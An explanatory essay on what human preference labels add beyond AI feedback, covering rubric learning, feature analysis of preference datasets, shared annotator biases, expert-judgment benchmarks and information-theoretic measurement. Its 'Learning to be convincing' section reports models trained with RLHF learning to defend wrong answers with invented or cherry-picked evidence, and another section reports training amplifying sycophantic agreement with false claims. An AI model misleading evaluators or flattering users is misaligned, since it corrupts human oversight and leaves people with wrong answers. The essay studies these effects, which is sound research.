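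General criteria aren't always enough to judge an answer. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) tested whether rubrics could predict which of two research reports people would prefer. General rubrics written by people did little better than chance. A model that wrote a new rubric for each question was right about 61% of the time when trained on an AI judge's scores and about 65% when trained on human preferences. Training on both was less than one point better than training on human preferences alone. People apparently can't write down in advance everything they will want from a research report, even though sixteen general principles were enough to tell harmful answers from harmless ones.

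*VA-Judger* (2026) describes a reward model for video clips with sound. Its developers used labels from Google's Gemini in the first stage of training. But on 200 pairs of clips with similar overall quality, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people only 60% of the time, so annotators labelled all 9,146 such pairs. Gemini still wrote the detailed scores that the reward model learned to produce, and the developers kept only the 4,436 responses that matched the annotators' choices and reasons.

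If the person was equally likely to choose either clip, 60% agreement means that Gemini's label provided only about 0.03 bits of information about their choice. How much better another judge could do depends on how often two people agree on such close comparisons. If they agree only 65% of the time, most of Gemini's disagreements with people may be due to noise in people's choices.

### What a tie proves

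A tie between RLAIF and RLHF shows only that AI labels could replace human labels on that task, as measured by that test. The test may also miss small differences. Lee and colleagues collected about 2,000 rating instances across all their tasks, too few to reliably detect a gap of one or two percentage points.

Even when AI feedback ties with human feedback, people may have contributed to the result, because the AI labeler may itself have been trained on human feedback. If the labeler started from the same pretrained model as the policy, then by the data-processing inequality its labels can't contain more new information about what people want than the human feedback it trained on and the instructions in its prompt. A million AI labels may be very useful for training, but they derive from what people already provided. Human feedback can therefore be reused, which is a good reason to stop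 paying for the same judgments again. Reuse stops working when people change their minds, as Anthropic's researchers did about evasive answers, or when the labeler has to judge something that the original feedback didn't cover.

A comparison of human and AI feedback also depends on who rates the results. Suppose one model learns to write notes from the labels of Sam's colleagues and another from the labels of an AI assistant. The first writes in lower case, as everyone in the office does, and the second writes formally. Raters who have never worked there would probably prefer the formal notes, so the AI labels would seem better even though only the colleagues' labels contained information about how the office writes.

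## What do human preference labels actually contain?

Short descriptions, such as "uses lists" or "refuses the request", can capture much of what preference labels reveal about people's choices. These descriptions vary between datasets, and some describe habits that no developer would want a model to learn.

A reward model scores an answer without showing what people liked about it. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find out without guessing the possible reasons in advance.

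### From labels to features

Their method has three steps:

1. An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one response's list from the other's represents how the two differ. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what separates the responses, for example "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the description only if the results clearly correlate with the feature.
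3. A regression estimates how each feature changes a response's chance of winning.

For feature *j*, the regression is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)}}$$

Here zⱼ is how much more of the feature A has than B, and ℓ is the difference in word count. The labels determine α, βⱼ and γ. A positive βⱼ means that people tend to choose the response with more of the feature, even when both are equally long.

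The researchers tested the features using AUC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a random pair where people chose A than to a random pair where they chose B. Guessing gives 0.5. Over five datasets, the features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same labels. On average, about four active features per pair captured 67% of the reward model's gain over chance.

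Results on individual datasets varied widely around that average. The features captured 93% of the gain on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, but only 30% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of crowd workers' judgments. One reason may be that the features describe only the responses, not the prompt. Whether a response suits its prompt seems to matter more in HH-RLHF than elsewhere, although taking the prompt into account closed only a small part of the gap.

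Movva and colleagues also removed questions with right answers, such as mathematics and coding, so these results are mostly about taste and advice.

The reward models also failed to predict many of the labels. On Community Alignment, a dataset designed to cover diverse values, the best one correctly predicted 68.6% of new labels, and a model almost three times the size predicted 68.7%. If the best model had the same confidence in every prediction, its predictions would account for about 0.1 bits of each label. The other 0.9 bits could be noise, differences between annotators, or patterns that neither model learned.

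### People can only choose between the answers they see

Movva and colleagues call a feature that differs between the two responses a measurable preference, and they call a feature that predicts the label an expressed preference. If both responses to every prompt reflect secular values, the labels can't show whether people would have liked a more traditional answer, however many labels there are. In the formula for non-redundant information, X includes the candidate responses, and a label provides no information about a feature they all share.

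PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the content of preference labels depends on the responses developers give people to compare. Both projects asked people to start conversations about their values. PRISM took its responses from 21 models, and the responses differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model would discuss a subject like abortion at all. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses to each prompt, with instructions to reflect diverse values. These responses differed more in content, for example whether they recommended luxury or budget options.

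Developers can check for this before paying for any labels, since the first two steps of the method don't use them. The check matters for RLHF because the responses often come from the model being trained. If that model writes only formal notes, Sam's colleagues can't pick a casual one.

Many differences also don't matter much to voters. On Chatbot Arena, Movva and colleagues found 22 features they could reliably describe, but only seven had a clear effect on the votes.

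### The same feature can win or lose

These are some of the effects they found, with length held constant:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
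| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

Flippant jokes make people more likely to prefer an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena, but less likely in HH-RLHF. Reddit users like a critical stance, while Community Alignment's annotators dislike one. Developers often mix such datasets, so the opposing preferences may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways.

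A pretrained model has read plenty of Reddit and may well know that its users like jokes. But the question "which answer is better?" doesn't tell it whether to judge as a Reddit user would. (Whose preferences should count is a separate question.)

Hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain the sustainability result, because about 75% of Community Alignment's annotators described themselves as politically left or centre. In one example, a person asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the environment. The annotators probably found this irrelevant. But the label doesn't record their reason, so a reward model could learn to penalise environmental advice even when somebody asks for it.

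The votes against refusals are a more serious problem. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one model had rightly refused a toxic request and the other had often written something unsafe. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. A reward model trained on Arena votes got only 8.9% of the safety questions on RewardBench 2 right, while guessing would get 25%.

Movva and colleagues then swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest. The reward model's accuracy on safety questions rose by 37 points to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other skills such as mathematics. It still got most of the safety questions wrong, and the researchers didn't use it to train a chatbot.

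The original votes contained reliable information about what these voters liked, but the researchers judged that a model shouldn't learn it. So information can be new to a model and still be unwanted. If B in the formula stands for a safe assistant, the voters' preference for unsafe answers counts as noise, but a reward model learns it as readily as anything else that predicts the labels.

### One weight per person

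A single weight for each feature also hides differences between annotators. The Community Alignment dataset records who gave each label, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much each feature's weight varies from person to person. They assumed the weights for feature j follow a bell curve with mean βⱼ and standard deviation τⱼ.

The most divisive feature was writing in paragraphs instead of lists. Its average weight was −0.37, so most people preferred lists, but its standard deviation was 0.42, almost twice that of any other feature. An estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. A model trained on everyone's labels would format its answers the wrong way for them.

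Adjusting only this weight, using up to 16 conversations from an annotator, improved predictions of that person's other choices by up to 1.1% in AUC. The gain is small, but it comes from changing a single number per person. The researchers limited the adjustment to formatting because adapting a model to each user's politics could create echo chambers.

### Short rules that a model can't guess

Labels can also be compressed into written rules. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses Constitutional AI by starting with the labels and looking for principles that would produce them. A language model proposes principles that could explain the choice in each labelled pair. The program groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests how often each one agrees with the labels, and selects the best few. A language model then tries to reproduce the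 labels using this list.

| Labels | Reproduced without principles | Reproduced with principles |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tastes, such as cats over dogs | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| People's choices on AlpacaEval | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| The same choices, reversed | 26.9% | 66.4% |

The invented tastes were for cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon over raspberry ice cream. As with the habits of Sam's office, each rule takes only a few words to state, but GPT-3.5 Turbo had no way to guess it. (This test used only 30 pairs, the same ones that the principles came from, so 86.7% is probably too high for new pairs.)

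AlpacaEval is a set of comparisons that four people each judged. On new pairs from this set, GPT-4o agreed with the majority 72.6% of the time without the principles and slightly less often with them. It may have followed the principles even where they were cruder than its own judgment. GPT-4o had been through post-training, so this doesn't show that a base model would have done as well.

The reversed labels show why adding up how surprising each label is on its own would greatly overstate how much a model can learn from the whole dataset. GPT-4o disagreed with 73% of them, so at first most labels would be a surprise. But nearly all the new information in them is one instruction, "do the opposite". Reversing GPT-4o's choices reproduced 72.3% of the labels, more than the written principles did. In the story of Alice and Bob, the first few reversed labels would take many bits to send, but once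 Bob's model had learned the pattern, the rest would take no more than ordinary labels.

Findeis and colleagues warn that very different lists of principles can fit the same labels equally well, and that the people who chose the labels may not have used any of the listed principles. A list can also leave out something important. When Movva and colleagues ran this method on the Arena votes, none of the resulting principles captured the preference for unsafe answers.

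A third approach is to ask a model to explain each choice. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) showed GPT-4o 18,319 pairs of Arena responses with the votes, and asked why people had voted as they did. GPT-4o named 4,469 different preferences. The researchers grouped similar ones and found that 21 categories, such as clarity, thoroughness and accuracy, covered more than 89% of them. Fifty human raters then looked at some of the pairs and the votes, and chose "other reason(s)" only 8.35% of the time.

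The study didn't test whether the 21 categories can reproduce 89% of the votes, and GPT-4o wrote its reasons after seeing which answer had won. The categories include both "thoroughness" and "concise", so they can explain a win by either the longer or the shorter answer. They are better seen as a vocabulary for describing preferences, and you still need the label to know which word applies.

A model can produce such a vocabulary without any labels. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model suggest reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, then condense the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions. These included privacy for moral dilemmas and emotional depth for films. In experiments with about 450 people each, preference models built on these dimensions predicted people's new choices better than models built on random dimensions.

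The language model could make good guesses about what people might care about before it saw any of their choices. It still needed each person's choices to learn how much that person cared about privacy, or whether they liked emotional films. Fifteen dimensions covered only 6% of the variation between chatbot answers, compared with 14–17% for dilemmas, films and wines, although much of the remaining variation may not matter to anyone.

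### Mistakes that people share

Annotators often disagree, as the InstructGPT contractors did. A reward model can average out random mistakes, but not ones that most people make in the same direction.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report figures that suggest people often make the same mistakes. Students judged whether computer programs were correct. Two students' judgments had a correlation of 0.63, but the correlation between students' judgments and the truth was only 0.49. If their mistakes had been unrelated, two students' judgments would have had a correlation of only about 0.49², or 0.24, so they evidently tended to be fooled by the same programs. Most checked a program by running two or three simple tests, so many would accept one that handled easy cases but failed on hard ones.

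A preference for longer responses is the best-known shared bias. Findeis and colleagues had a model apply the rule "choose the response that is overly lengthy", and the results matched 57.1% of Arena votes and 57.7% of PRISM's choices. A rule favouring numbered lists applied to only 18% of PRISM's pairs, but matched people's choices in 72% of those. Longer answers often contain more information, so people aren't always wrong to prefer them, but a model can learn to write longer answers that are no more informative.

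Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, may be another. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites work by Mrinank Sharma and others, who found that matching a user's views was among the best predictors of preference in HH-RLHF. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured a fairly small effect. They had an AI model grade how far each response agreed with the user's claims:

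| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

A good part of the effect came from cases where the user was right, so agreeing wasn't sycophancy. When users made valid factual claims, the more agreeable response led by about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable response still led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. These results are evidence against the idea that people reward flattery everywhere, though Arena voters do seem to reward it on moral questions.

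Even a modest bias can have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Let g be 1 if a response agrees with a user's false claim and 0 if it doesn't. Training then changes the rate of agreement by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,\, e^{r/\beta})}{Z}$$

The covariance is over the starting model's responses. It is positive if the responses that agree have a higher average e^(r/β) than the ones that don't.

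Suppose people choose the agreeing response 59% of the time when the two responses are otherwise equal. (This is roughly its share in HH-RLHF when ties are excluded, although those cases include valid claims.) Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is a reward gap of 0.36. With β at 0.1, training would then raise a model's rate of agreeing with a false claim from 30% to 94%. A model that started at 0.1% would reach only about 4%, so a model that is already confident about the facts has some protection.

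This example assumes that the reward depends only on agreement, but in real reward models it also depends on accuracy. Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps in favour of agreement were common in their experiments and changed behaviour in every setup they tried.

### Learning to be convincing

Wen and colleagues tested what happens when a model trains on judgments that people find hard to make. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. They trained one version of it with a reward model based on Arena votes, and another with a reward model based on people's evaluations of such arguments. A second model wrote programs and got a reward for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how the student evaluators checked code.

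People then judged the outputs, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. They approved outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often after RLHF than before, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. The judges also got worse at spotting mistakes. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 41.0% of the original model's answers and 65.1% of the answers from the version trained on evaluations of arguments. Their judgments of that version were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

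The trained model learned to defend wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence. Its programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes people look for.

The models were small, and the judges had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens. The programming reward only simulated human judgment. So the experiment doesn't show how often today's assistants mislead people. Judges with more time or better tools might do much better, as the Skywork-Reward-V2 annotators did with their tools.

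Nobody in the experiment wanted the models to mislead anyone. The labels contained information about what convinces people, which in these tasks differed from what is correct. Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't fix this, because a reward model would get better at predicting what people accept after three minutes of reading.

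## Which judgments still have to come from people?

A model can lack a judgment because nobody wrote it down in text available for training, as with the lower-case notes in Sam's office. The training text can also contain both a judgment and its opposite many times, leaving the model unable to identify which one applies.

Individual tastes are mostly absent from pretraining text. Most disagreements between large groups do appear there, but they are unresolved. Expert judgment is harder to classify, partly because experts often disagree about the cases where a model's help would be most useful.

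### Asking one person

A language model can ask people what they want. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 question people for up to five minutes on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. For comparison, other participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences or labelled real articles as interesting or not. All 388 participants then answered yes or no to new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their answers.

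The researchers chose topics where pretraining can't supply a single correct answer. They measured how much people differed on each test question and found an average entropy of 0.77 bits, about the same as when people split 77 to 23. So a model that predicted the group's split on every question exactly would still lack, on average, that much information about each person's answer, although some of it is noise.

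Questioning people improved GPT-4's predictions on all three subjects: articles, moral reasoning and email addresses. For email addresses, the improvement was statistically clear only when GPT-4 made up addresses for people to accept or reject. On articles, questioning worked significantly better than having people label examples. It beat people's own written descriptions less consistently, in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when speed also counted. Yes-or-no questions were the most reliable method and beat the written descriptions on every subject, though the moral reasoning result could be due to chance.

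A few answers can reveal many of a person's preferences because the model has already learned which preferences tend to occur together. Somebody who mentions training for a marathon has roughly answered hundreds of questions about articles, since the model was trained on plenty of text about what runners like. GPT-4 also wrote all the questions, so it had already learned a good deal about how people might differ, but it still needed their answers.

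When people describe what they want, they leave out some preferences that emerge only when they have to decide a particular case. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". People who described their taste in articles rated how well they had covered it at 5.3 out of 7, but lowered the rating to 3.9 after seeing the test articles.

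Li and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with GPT-4 playing invented characters. The simulations predicted fairly well which questioning methods would work best in the tasks about articles and email addresses, but not in the moral reasoning task. All of the experiments used a 2023 model, and the human participants were English speakers from the United States. Newer models probably ask better questions, but people still have to answer them.

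### Demographics, interviews and past answers

How much a model can predict about a person depends on the information it has been given about them. Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each (*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, 2024). A language model then read each transcript and predicted that person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about attitudes and behaviour.

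After a two-hour interview with each participant, the model predicted about 69% of their survey answers correctly. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only 81% of the time, so the model did about 85% as well as the people themselves. With only a person's age, gender, race and political views, it did about 71% as well. The interview raised that figure by 14 points, which is a useful gain, but two hours is a lot to ask of someone who just wants a note written.

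Models can also use a person's past answers to predict new ones. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, gave models about 2,000 people's answers to hundreds of questions. The models predicted about 72% of each person's answers to other questions, while people repeated their own answers about 82% of the time. These figures can't be compared directly with the interview study's because the questions were different.

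High accuracy can also be misleading. If 70% of people agree with a statement, a model that always predicts agreement is right 70% of the time without using any information about individuals. In 19 further studies, Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) tested models built from the same people's answers. The correlation between predicted and actual answers averaged only about 0.2. A correlation of that size accounts for about 4% of the variation between people.

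Fitting a separate formatting weight to each Community Alignment annotator also brought only a small gain.

A model can make decent guesses about a person from a short description, and better ones from a long conversation. But most of what distinguishes one person from similar people isn't in the pretraining text, unless that person is famous or writes a lot online. In that respect, a real person's tastes are like the invented preference for poems about the sun, except that they can be at least partly predicted from what else the person likes.

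### When groups want different things

A pretrained model can often already produce the kinds of answers that different groups want. Its training data includes both secular and religious advice about marriage, for example, and it could write either. To find out who wants which, developers need labels that include some information about the people who gave them.

PRISM was an early attempt to study how preferences for chatbot answers differ between people. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries. Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot. They then held up to six conversations each and scored the opening answers of up to four models. The dataset links these scores to the surveys, so a researcher can check whether, say, older people prefer different answers.

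Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) began the Community Alignment dataset by surveying 15,000 people in the United States, Brazil, India, France and Italy. People's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models, so the project used deliberately varied answers. The dataset has almost 200,000 comparisons and records who made each one.

Without such records, a 60–40 split between two answers could mean that everyone is nearly indifferent, or that 60% of people strongly prefer one answer and 40% strongly prefer the other. A developer would probably want to handle these cases differently, but a standard reward model learns the same small score gap from both.

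In the second situation, collecting more labels doesn't help. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, prove that a single Bradley–Terry reward model has irreducible error when the labels come from a mixture of groups with different preferences. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are three answers and two groups of equal size. Both groups prefer A to B by a reward gap of 2. Group 1 also prefers B to C by 2, while group 2 prefers C to B by 2. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives these probabilities:

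| Choice | Group 1 | Group 2 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| B over C | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| A over C | 98% | 50% | 74% |

A single reward model has to give each answer one score. To match the first row, A must score 2 points more than B, and to match the second row, B and C must have equal scores. But then A also scores 2 points more than C, which predicts 88% in the last row instead of 74%. No set of scores fits all three rows, even with infinitely many labels.

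The single model loses even more when it predicts individual choices. Between B and C, it can do no better than assign each a 50% probability, so each label carries one bit of surprise. A model given the person's group would assign 88% to the more likely choice, which reduces the average surprise to 0.53 bits. Leaving out the group therefore adds 0.47 bits to every such comparison, even though a single bit is enough to specify which of the two groups somebody is in.

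Shen and colleagues respond by learning several reward models from ordinary comparisons, then weighting each one according to the context. This helps when some context is available and the assistant can give different people different answers.

Sometimes a chatbot has to follow the same policy for everyone, for example when a company decides whether it will discuss abortion at all. Preference labels can show that 60% of people want one policy and 40% want another, but not whether the majority should get its way, whether strong feelings should count for more, or whether there should be a compromise. Pretraining includes a great deal of political philosophy, so the model can argue for any of these. People still have to choose among them, and collecting more preference labels on individual answers won't settle that choice.

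### Choices don't reveal values on their own

It is hard to infer what even one person wants from their choices, because people make mistakes and a record of their choices doesn't mark which ones were mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann prove that no amount of observed behaviour can settle what a person wants without further assumptions.

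They describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. A perfectly rational person has a planner that always picks the action with the highest reward, and a real person has one that gets tired and forgets things. Together they produce the policy π, which is everything the person would do in every situation:

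$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer can at best learn π, and many combinations of p and R produce the same π. Three of them are always available:

- The person is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what they do.
- The person is perfectly *anti*-rational, always picks the worst action, and values the opposite.
- The person values nothing at all, and the planner simply contains a list of what to do.

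These are all silly, and the usual way to get rid of silly explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. Write K for Kolmogorov complexity, or shortest program length. Any pair that correctly explains the behaviour can also be used to compute it, so

$$K(\pi) \le K(p,R) + c$$

for some small constant c. The sensible explanation therefore can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But each of the silly explanations only needs a description of the behaviour plus a short instruction such as "value exactly this", so its complexity is at most K(π) plus another small constant. A learner that favours simplicity has no reason to choose the sensible explanation, and may even favour a silly one, because the real combination of human values and human errors contains details that behaviour alone doesn't require.

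This matters for preference labels because a learner should adopt the evaluators' values but not their errors. When the student evaluators approved incorrect programs, they presumably wanted correct ones and missed the bugs. A learner that assumed they were rational would conclude that they like programs with well-hidden bugs, which fits the labels equally well.

Yet people infer each other's values all the time, and they mostly agree. If somebody drops a cup and swears, nobody concludes that they wanted it broken. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this agreement by saying that people share assumptions about what others value and the mistakes they make, and that these assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the observed behaviour.

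A pretrained model might have learned from text the assumptions it needs to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. People often write about regrets, excuses and bad decisions, and many characters in novels act against their own interests. A model that has learned to predict such text has probably learned that people hate losing their keys and that a tired programmer misses bugs. "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves its theorem for a learner that has only behaviour and a preference for simplicity, which is a poor description of a language model.

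I think this reply is mostly right for ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't remove the human decision.

Text is also a record of behaviour, so treating "I wish I hadn't" as evidence of what the writer really values is one more assumption, though hardly anyone would dispute it. Many other assumptions are disputed. For example, Movva and colleagues treated Chatbot Arena's votes against refusals as expressing a preference that a model shouldn't learn, but many of the voters would presumably say they meant it. The model can describe both positions, but it can't determine from the votes which one its developers should adopt.

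### Can models judge research proposals?

Experts are expensive, so developers would particularly like to replace their judgments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of replacement on proposals for AI safety research, where a program can't check whether an answer is right.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

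Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, picked the researcher's favourite of two proposals 60% of the time, while other researchers would pick it an estimated 77% of the time. If either proposal was equally likely to be the favourite beforehand, another researcher's opinion gives about 0.22 bits of information about the researcher's choice, and Fable 5's gives about 0.03 bits.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and the true margin is probably wider because the pairs reuse the same 50 proposals. Fable 5 also had the highest score of 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed at random, the highest score would have been about 60% on average. Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest reasoning effort and 60% at its highest, which is some evidence that it wasn't just lucky, but with so few pairs this difference could also be noise.

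Doing well on other tasks doesn't seem to be enough. Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

The human figure of 77% needs careful reading too, because it measures how often researchers agree on pairs where one of them has a strong opinion. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely better than chance, so one researcher's first impression of an average pair of proposals would tell you almost nothing about another's. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments that researchers were strongly confident about after discussion, and rose further when they also required a clear gap in scores.

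The 77% is also an estimate based on separate scores, because often no other researcher had read both proposals in a pair. For the 50 pairs where one had, Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement.

In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that the researchers could talk to each other and the models couldn't. The research team accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion, but argued that a reasoning model should be able to use its thinking time at least as well as a staged conversation. Another reader calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

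### What the models got wrong

The models had trouble partly because they applied the wrong standard. The researchers' instructions, which the models also saw, were not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. But when two proposals answered the same question, the models often judged them on that anyway.

This seems to have lowered Fable 5's score a lot. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions, which is much closer to the researchers' accuracy. Its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. Across the models tested, removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Eighteen pairs is a tiny sample, but a score that far below half suggests that the model detects a difference between the proposals but counts it in favor of the wrong one. If so, the model mostly lacks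 information about which standard to use, and a better prompt might supply it.

Other failures look harder to fix. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Showing the models examples of researchers' preferences helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Claude Opus 5. Baig and colleagues concluded from the models' explanations that the models were often just checking which techniques a particular researcher liked.

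The recorded discussions also suggest what experts know that others don't. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one was unaware of earlier work. A model with a good search tool could avoid both mistakes. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, so somebody would have to specify the weights. The largest share, 23%, came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would still work on future models. Neither the researchers nor the pretraining text can settle that, because nobody has run the experiment.

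### Is agreement with experts the right standard?

A model that judged better than these researchers would disagree with them whenever they were wrong, and TASTE would count each disagreement as a mistake. A low score can therefore mean bad judgment or unusually good judgment. Given the swapped-order results, unusually good judgment seems unlikely to me, but the test can't rule it out.

Larger tests of the same kind don't solve this. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has far more data than TASTE, with 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a major conference. But the proposals are labelled with the reviewers' scores for soundness, which are still opinions.

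*TastyBench* instead measures taste by how quickly a paper gathers citations. Frontier models were quite bad at predicting this from summaries, though the researchers suspect that citations are a flawed measure. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares proposals that models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with papers published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models chose the same tasks and methods as the papers, but rarely the same concrete plans.

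To check whether the plans nobody else had thought of were brilliant, experts compared the models' proposals with real papers without knowing which were which. In their ratings, the models' proposals trailed the papers most on expected success, and those that resembled no human paper did worst. This counts against the models having found opportunities everyone else missed, though the reviewers may share the blind spots of the people who wrote the papers.

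The clearest way to test a judgment is to compare it with what actually happened. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Jiaxin Wen, Chenglei Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of research ideas that other people had already tested, and asked human experts and language models which idea in each pair had done better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, about as often as chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that had trained on about 6,000 earlier pairs and could look up papers was right 64.4% of the time. Frontier models without that training did no better than chance.

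Luo and colleagues (2024) gave neuroscience experts and language models two versions of a paper's abstract, one with the real results and one with altered results. The experts picked the real one 63% of the time, and the language models did so 81% of the time.

A model trained to agree perfectly with the language-processing experts would have been right about half the time. For questions like these, the useful feedback comes from experiments people run. *TASTE* asks about something harder to determine, since a proposal can be important and still fail.

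### Where specialists have written down their criteria

Models are much better judges when specialists have explained what a good answer contains. For *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI had 262 physicians write criteria for answers to health questions, such as whether the answer tells someone with certain symptoms to get emergency care. GPT-4.1 then graded whether answers met the criteria. On five of seven themes, its grades matched physicians' grades better than the average physician's did.

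*GDPval* (2025), also from OpenAI, covers finished work from 44 occupations, including law and nursing. Specialists compared pieces of work without an answer key and agreed with each other 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. The gap is five points, compared with 17 on TASTE, so the low scores on research proposals don't carry over to all professional work.

GPT-4.1 saved the physicians from marking thousands of answers, but it applied standards that they had written. A model that knows some medicine can usually tell from reading an answer whether it mentions emergency care. The TASTE researchers also had a rubric, but it helped much less, because a question like "Is this research important?" still requires the judgment that the rubric was supposed to replace.

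## How can the non-redundant part of human feedback be measured?

Researchers can measure what human labels add by hiding some of them and checking how much better a model predicts the hidden labels after training on the rest. The improvement is a measure of the non-redundant information in the labels, but mistakes in the test can make people's contribution look several times larger than it is.

### Predicting hidden labels

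The usual score is log loss, the average of −log₂ *p* over the hidden labels, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Suppose a pretrained model with no training on human labels scores 0.95 bits per label. The researchers train a copy on several thousand labels from the same source, and the copy scores 0.80. The estimate is

$$\hat I = 0.95 - 0.80 = 0.15 \text{ bits per label}$$

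If each model is equally confident in all its predictions, and right as often as its confidence implies, this is the difference between correctly predicting 63% and 76% of people's choices.

Both scores include the random noise in the labels, so the subtraction removes it. Write *D* for the training labels and *L* for a hidden one. With perfect predictors, the difference would be the information that *D* gives about *L*. If the labels are related to each other only through *B*, the behaviour people want, the data-processing inequality gives

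$$I(D; L \mid M, X) \;\le\; I(B; L \mid M, X)$$

The right-hand side is the non-redundant information in a label. The left-hand side gets closer to it as the training labels narrow down what *B* is.

Labels can also be related because annotators make the same mistakes. If most annotators favor answers just because they are long, the model learns to predict that preference too, and the estimate counts it as information. The estimate would also count Chatbot Arena's votes for unsafe answers as information.

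The 0.15 bits are the saving on each new label, not the amount each training label contributed. If everyone in Sam's office writes in lower case, a model could learn that rule from a few labels, and the rule would then help predict every later choice. Donoway and colleagues' excess description length measures the total a model learned from its training set.

Researchers more often report accuracy, which can hide a large loss of information. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed 30% of the labels in four preference datasets. Reward models trained on the altered data kept 79% to 95% of their original accuracy, but their predictions moved towards 50%. Suppose people choose response A 90% of the time. After the reversals, A wins only 66% of the training comparisons. A reward model that learns the 66% rate still picks A, so its accuracy doesn't change, but its log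 loss on the original labels rises from 0.47 bits to 0.70 bits.

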